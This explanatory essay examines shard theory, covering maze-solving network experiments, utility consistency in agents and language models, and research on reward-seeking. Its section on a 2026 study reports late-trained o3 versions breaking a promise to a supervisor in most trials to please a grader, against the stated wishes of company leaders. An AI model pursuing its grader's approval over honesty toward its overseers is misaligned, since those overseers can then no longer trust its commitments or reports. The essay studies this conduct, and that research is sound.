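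Shard theory does contain the start of an explanation. The baby is supposed to learn from hunger not to dither, and an adult who keeps changing careers could learn from the wasted years in the same way. But that penalty comes long after the decisions that caused it, which makes credit assignment difficult. People also often worry about being inconsistent before it has harmed them.

Ruthenis's own explanation is that people examine their reactions and infer goals from them. Someone camping in a forest might feel alarmed by a crunching sound at night without knowing why. If they realise that the alarm protects them from ambush, they can plan to avoid ambush, perhaps by not camping beside a waterfall that would drown out such sounds. They may then see avoiding ambush as part of staying alive, and keep generalising until they have combined many separate reactions into a few general goals. The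 experiments with swapped photographs offer some support, because wrongly inferring a preference apparently led people to make later choices that fit it.

A shard theorist who commented on Ruthenis's model doubted that most caring works as the model describes. The commenter argued that broad values, such as wanting to go home or to make people happy, are already active in many situations, so they can guide people in new ones without a worked-out system of norms. On this view, shards direct the planner, whereas in Ruthenis's model the planner increasingly overrides them.

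*The Mind as an Operating System* (2026), a conference abstract, proposes that agency requires governance rather than unity. An operating system controls when each program runs and what resources it can use, but doesn't do the program's work. On this proposal, the self similarly regulates motives it didn't create, and regulating them successfully produces the feeling of being a single "I".

The abstract treats "capture" as a more serious failure than fragmentation. In capture, priorities absorbed from parents or culture take control and shut out the person's own emotions. Someone in this state can behave coherently, feel authentic and harm others without distress. The abstract names three regimes (Sovereign, Instable and Colonized) and predicts that patterns of brain activity and behaviour will match a person's regime better than they match the person's psychiatric diagnosis. It reports no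 data, and testing the prediction would require identifying a person's regime without using those patterns.

Shard theory also allows for something like capture, since a shard that had kept its rivals from being rewarded would make a person look coherent. To identify capture, shard theorists would have to look at how the person's values interact now, for example at whether a long-neglected concern for friends can still change their plans. They couldn't identify it by asking where a value came from, because in their account parents and teachers supplied many of the rewards that formed a person's values.

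## What trained neural networks show about the claim

The claim is easier to test in artificial neural networks than in people, because researchers choose every reward a network receives, can record all its internal activity and can change any part of it. Nobody can list all of a person's past rewards, or switch off one of their values to see what remains. If reward tends to produce separate influences that depend on the situation, researchers should be able to find one inside a network and alter it.

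After setting out shard theory with Pope, Turner stopped adding to it. He later wrote that this was partly because he hadn't confirmed some of his basic suspicions, including that real systems develop several situational shards. He looked for results instead, and found some in a network that solves mazes.

### Cheese or the corner

Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained this network by rewarding it whenever it reached a piece of cheese. In all 100,000 training mazes, the cheese was somewhere in the 25 squares at the top right. In later tests with cheese in other places, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top-right corner instead.

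*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), a project that Turner supervised, examines about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at a fork. The network reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A formula using three distances predicted the outcome correctly 82.4 per cent of the time, making about two-fifths fewer mistakes. The network's choice therefore depended partly on the situation, though the formula leaves much of it unexplained.

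The network was more likely to go to cheese near the corner, as shard theory predicts, because reaching cheese there had brought reward. It was also more likely to go to cheese that was close to the fork in a straight line, even after the researchers allowed for the number of steps needed to get there. Only the number of steps would matter for an agent looking for the shortest route, because it can't walk through walls. Mini and colleagues conclude that nearby cheese triggers the network's pull toward cheese. The network might instead estimate route lengths poorly and use straight-line distance as a rough guide.

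About halfway through the network, the researchers found that the activity of 11 of the 128 channels marked the position of the cheese. They replaced the activity in these channels with activity recorded in a different maze. This changed the network's most likely move at the fork in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11 per cent when it was in the same place. Raising a single value in one of these channels, out of 32,768 values at that stage of the network, was often enough to draw the network to the matching part of the maze. Moving the real cheese worked better still, so other parts of the network must also respond to it.

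The team could also weaken the pull of the cheese. Let *A* be the network's activity at the starting square and *A*₀ its activity at the same square with the cheese removed. They subtracted the difference:

*A* − (*A* − *A*₀) = *A*₀

One experiment measured the difference between a network's activity at the start of a maze with cheese and its activity at the start of the same maze without cheese. Subtracting this difference at the start leaves exactly the activity of the network in the maze without cheese. Continuing to subtract the same difference as the network moved made it much less likely to turn towards the cheese, but adding the difference did not make it more likely to.

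This result is weaker evidence than it seems. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that the subtraction often has the same effect as the network not perceiving the cheese, so it may have removed information about the cheese rather than a separate motive to seek it.

A similar edit strengthened the pull of the corner, but reversing the edit did not weaken it. When the researchers applied this edit and the cheese subtraction together, each still had its effect, which surprised them. But both edits push the network toward the corner rather than the cheese at a fork, so the result doesn't show that the two pulls are fully independent.

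The study answers part of Roger's objection that a single value network could explain everything shards explain. The single network it examined came to respond differently in different situations, as Roger expected. But researchers who examined its internals found a part related mainly to cheese, which they could not have discovered from its choices. The network's tendencies to head for the corner and for the cheese also came from the same rewards, because every piece of cheese in training was in the corner. If a shard is whatever developed from similar past rewards, both tendencies belong to one shard, although they lead to different places.

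### A single ranking in simpler mazes

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found more order in agents' preferences than the cheese study might suggest. They trained 108 agents in small mazes. Each learned to reach one kind of object, such as a red cross, and 96 of them then learned to reach another kind. They tested every agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, in 100 mazes per pair, and gave each object a score for each agent. If a single ranking describes an agent, applying softmax to two objects' scores should give the chance that the agent reaches each one first.

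An agent that picks crosses over rings 73 per cent of the time, and rings over diamonds just as often, should pick crosses over diamonds 88 per cent of the time. Training did not require this consistency, because the agents never had to choose between two rewarding objects. Yet when the scores were used to predict which object an agent would reach more often, in pairs left out when calculating those scores, they were right 89.7 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

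These agents behaved roughly as if they had one utility function. But each result is an average over 100 mazes, and averaging hides the effects of particular situations, as it did with schoolchildren's honesty. The cheese network might also look consistent if someone counted only how often it reached each goal.

Brown and Young also found that an agent's values depended on the order in which it was trained on different goals. After learning to pursue a second goal, agents kept some of their liking for the colour or shape of the first. If both goals had the same shape, the agent came to value that shape more, but it valued the new colour much less than it otherwise would have. For example, an agent trained on red crosses and then on black ones would learn little about black. This resembles blocking in animals, and it supports the claim that values reflect a history of rewards.

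### Whether language models have consistent preferences

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues looked for a similar ranking in language models. They asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, then checked whether one utility function could account for the answers. The fit improved as models became more capable. Some of the rankings were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's answers implied that it would give up about ten American lives to save one Japanese life.

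The researchers presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers, because models often favour whichever option comes first. This is reasonable for finding an overall ranking, but it averages out one effect of context. In 2025, Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell examined such effects directly and found that the cultural values models appeared to hold changed considerably with the question format. A model's agreement with a culture on some issues also poorly predicted its agreement on others.

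Ordinary conversations show more variety than questionnaires. In 2025 Saffron Huang and colleagues at Anthropic analysed 308,210 conversations in which its model Claude expressed some kind of judgement, and counted 3,307 different values. Claude stressed healthy boundaries when people asked about relationships and accuracy when they asked about disputed history. In 28.2 per cent of the conversations it strongly supported the values the user expressed, and in 3 per cent it strongly resisted them.

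None of this rules out a single utility function, because an assistant with one overall concern, such as giving good advice, would also discuss boundaries with some people and historical evidence with others. A better test would offer a model the same two outcomes during a coding task and during a conversation about bereavement. If the model reliably reversed its choice between the two contexts, a fixed ranking of the outcomes could not explain it.

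Some researchers use vocabulary close to shard theory's. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, suggests describing language models in terms of computations that particular contexts can activate and that influence the model's actions. The idea draws on an example from Turner's essay on reward. Betley recommends this language because it may be useful, but that doesn't show that models consist of such patterns.

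### Whether trained systems come to pursue reward

Turner argued that learners come to value the things that bring reward, not reward itself. Researchers can test this in language models by changing what a model believes about its reward and seeing whether its behaviour changes too.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them further on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader (the automated process that scores a model's work) that rewards finishing the task, and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a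 promise to a supervisor. They broke it this often:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version followed whatever it believed the grader wanted, even against the wishes of the company's leaders. Reversing both preferences matters because, if the documents had mentioned only the grader, a model trying to please its developers might have assumed that they wanted what the grader wanted. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of another model to please either the grader, users or the company's leaders, and the method correctly identified whom each copy had learned to please.

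This is good evidence that training with rewards can make a system care about how it will be judged. It counts against any general claim that learners don't come to pursue reward, but it fits Turner's account, in which reward can strengthen thoughts about reward that a learner already has. Both versions of o3 wrote about their graders in roughly 30 per cent of cases in tests designed to bring out reasoning about how they would be judged.

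A grader also differs somewhat from reward. A model that tries to satisfy a grader may be more like a student who writes what the examiner likes than a rat that presses a lever for electrical brain stimulation. The student cares about something in the world, the examiner's opinion, and may do so only because it leads to a good job. Højmark and colleagues say their measure can't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that wants it for some further purpose.

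They also expect reward-seeking to vary with context. A model might rely on simple habits of pleasing users in conversation, but reason about graders in coding tasks that resemble its training. If so, pursuing reward would be one contextual value among others, much like the hedonic shards that Pope and Turner allow for. The study tested only coding tasks, so it can't confirm this.

Not every model trained this way becomes a reward-seeker. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3 but did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after training on tasks with checkable answers.

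### What varied training favours

Rewards in many different situations could produce many separate values, as shard theory suggests, or one general strategy that works in all of them. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during training. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

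Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that training may favour a single goal that applies in every context because it is reinforced in more circumstances. Suppose a model earns 1,000 rewards, spread evenly over 10 kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind can contribute to at most 100 of them, while a strategy that works on every kind can contribute to all 1,000. With 100 kinds of task, the trick can contribute to at most 10.

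A general strategy must already occur now and then before reward can strengthen it. *Physics of RL* explores this with a toy model in which reasoning about reward starts out rare. The rarer it is, the more varied the training must be for it to take over. The threshold is close to a straight line on a log-log plot, so each tenfold drop in the starting frequency multiplies the variety needed by roughly the same factor.

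If people learned in the same way, a varied life should leave them with fewer values tied to particular settings and more general aims, such as winning approval. That would fit better with Ruthenis's view that people combine their reactions into broad goals than with a picture of hundreds of narrow shards. But the comparison is imperfect because a grader can score very different tasks on the same basis, whereas food, warmth and company satisfy different needs, and no single strategy reliably provides all of them.

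### From networks to brains

The cheese network shows that one learning process with one kind of reward can produce context-dependent influences that researchers can partly separate. Dulberg's simulation did not test this because its learners were built in. The cheese result doesn't establish that human brains are organised this way, since the network began without hunger or fear and its rewards all came from cheese. Language models are closer to people in what they can talk about, but they first learn from human writing. If a model's values vary with context, it may have learned this from that writing, and its own rewards may have contributed little.

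Experiments on animals are a better guide, and one from 1996 closely resembles the cheese study. Mark Packard and James McGaugh trained rats to find food in one arm of a cross-shaped maze, always starting from the same side. They then started the rats from the opposite side, so that going to the usual place and making the usual turn led to different arms. After eight days of training, most rats went to the usual place, and after 16 days, most made the usual turn. When the researchers temporarily silenced part of the striatum after 16 days, the rats went to the usual place again. The older tendency had survived while a newer one controlled what the rats did. But as with the cheese and the corner, both tendencies came from a single reward, so the experiment separates two ways of getting food, not two things a rat values.
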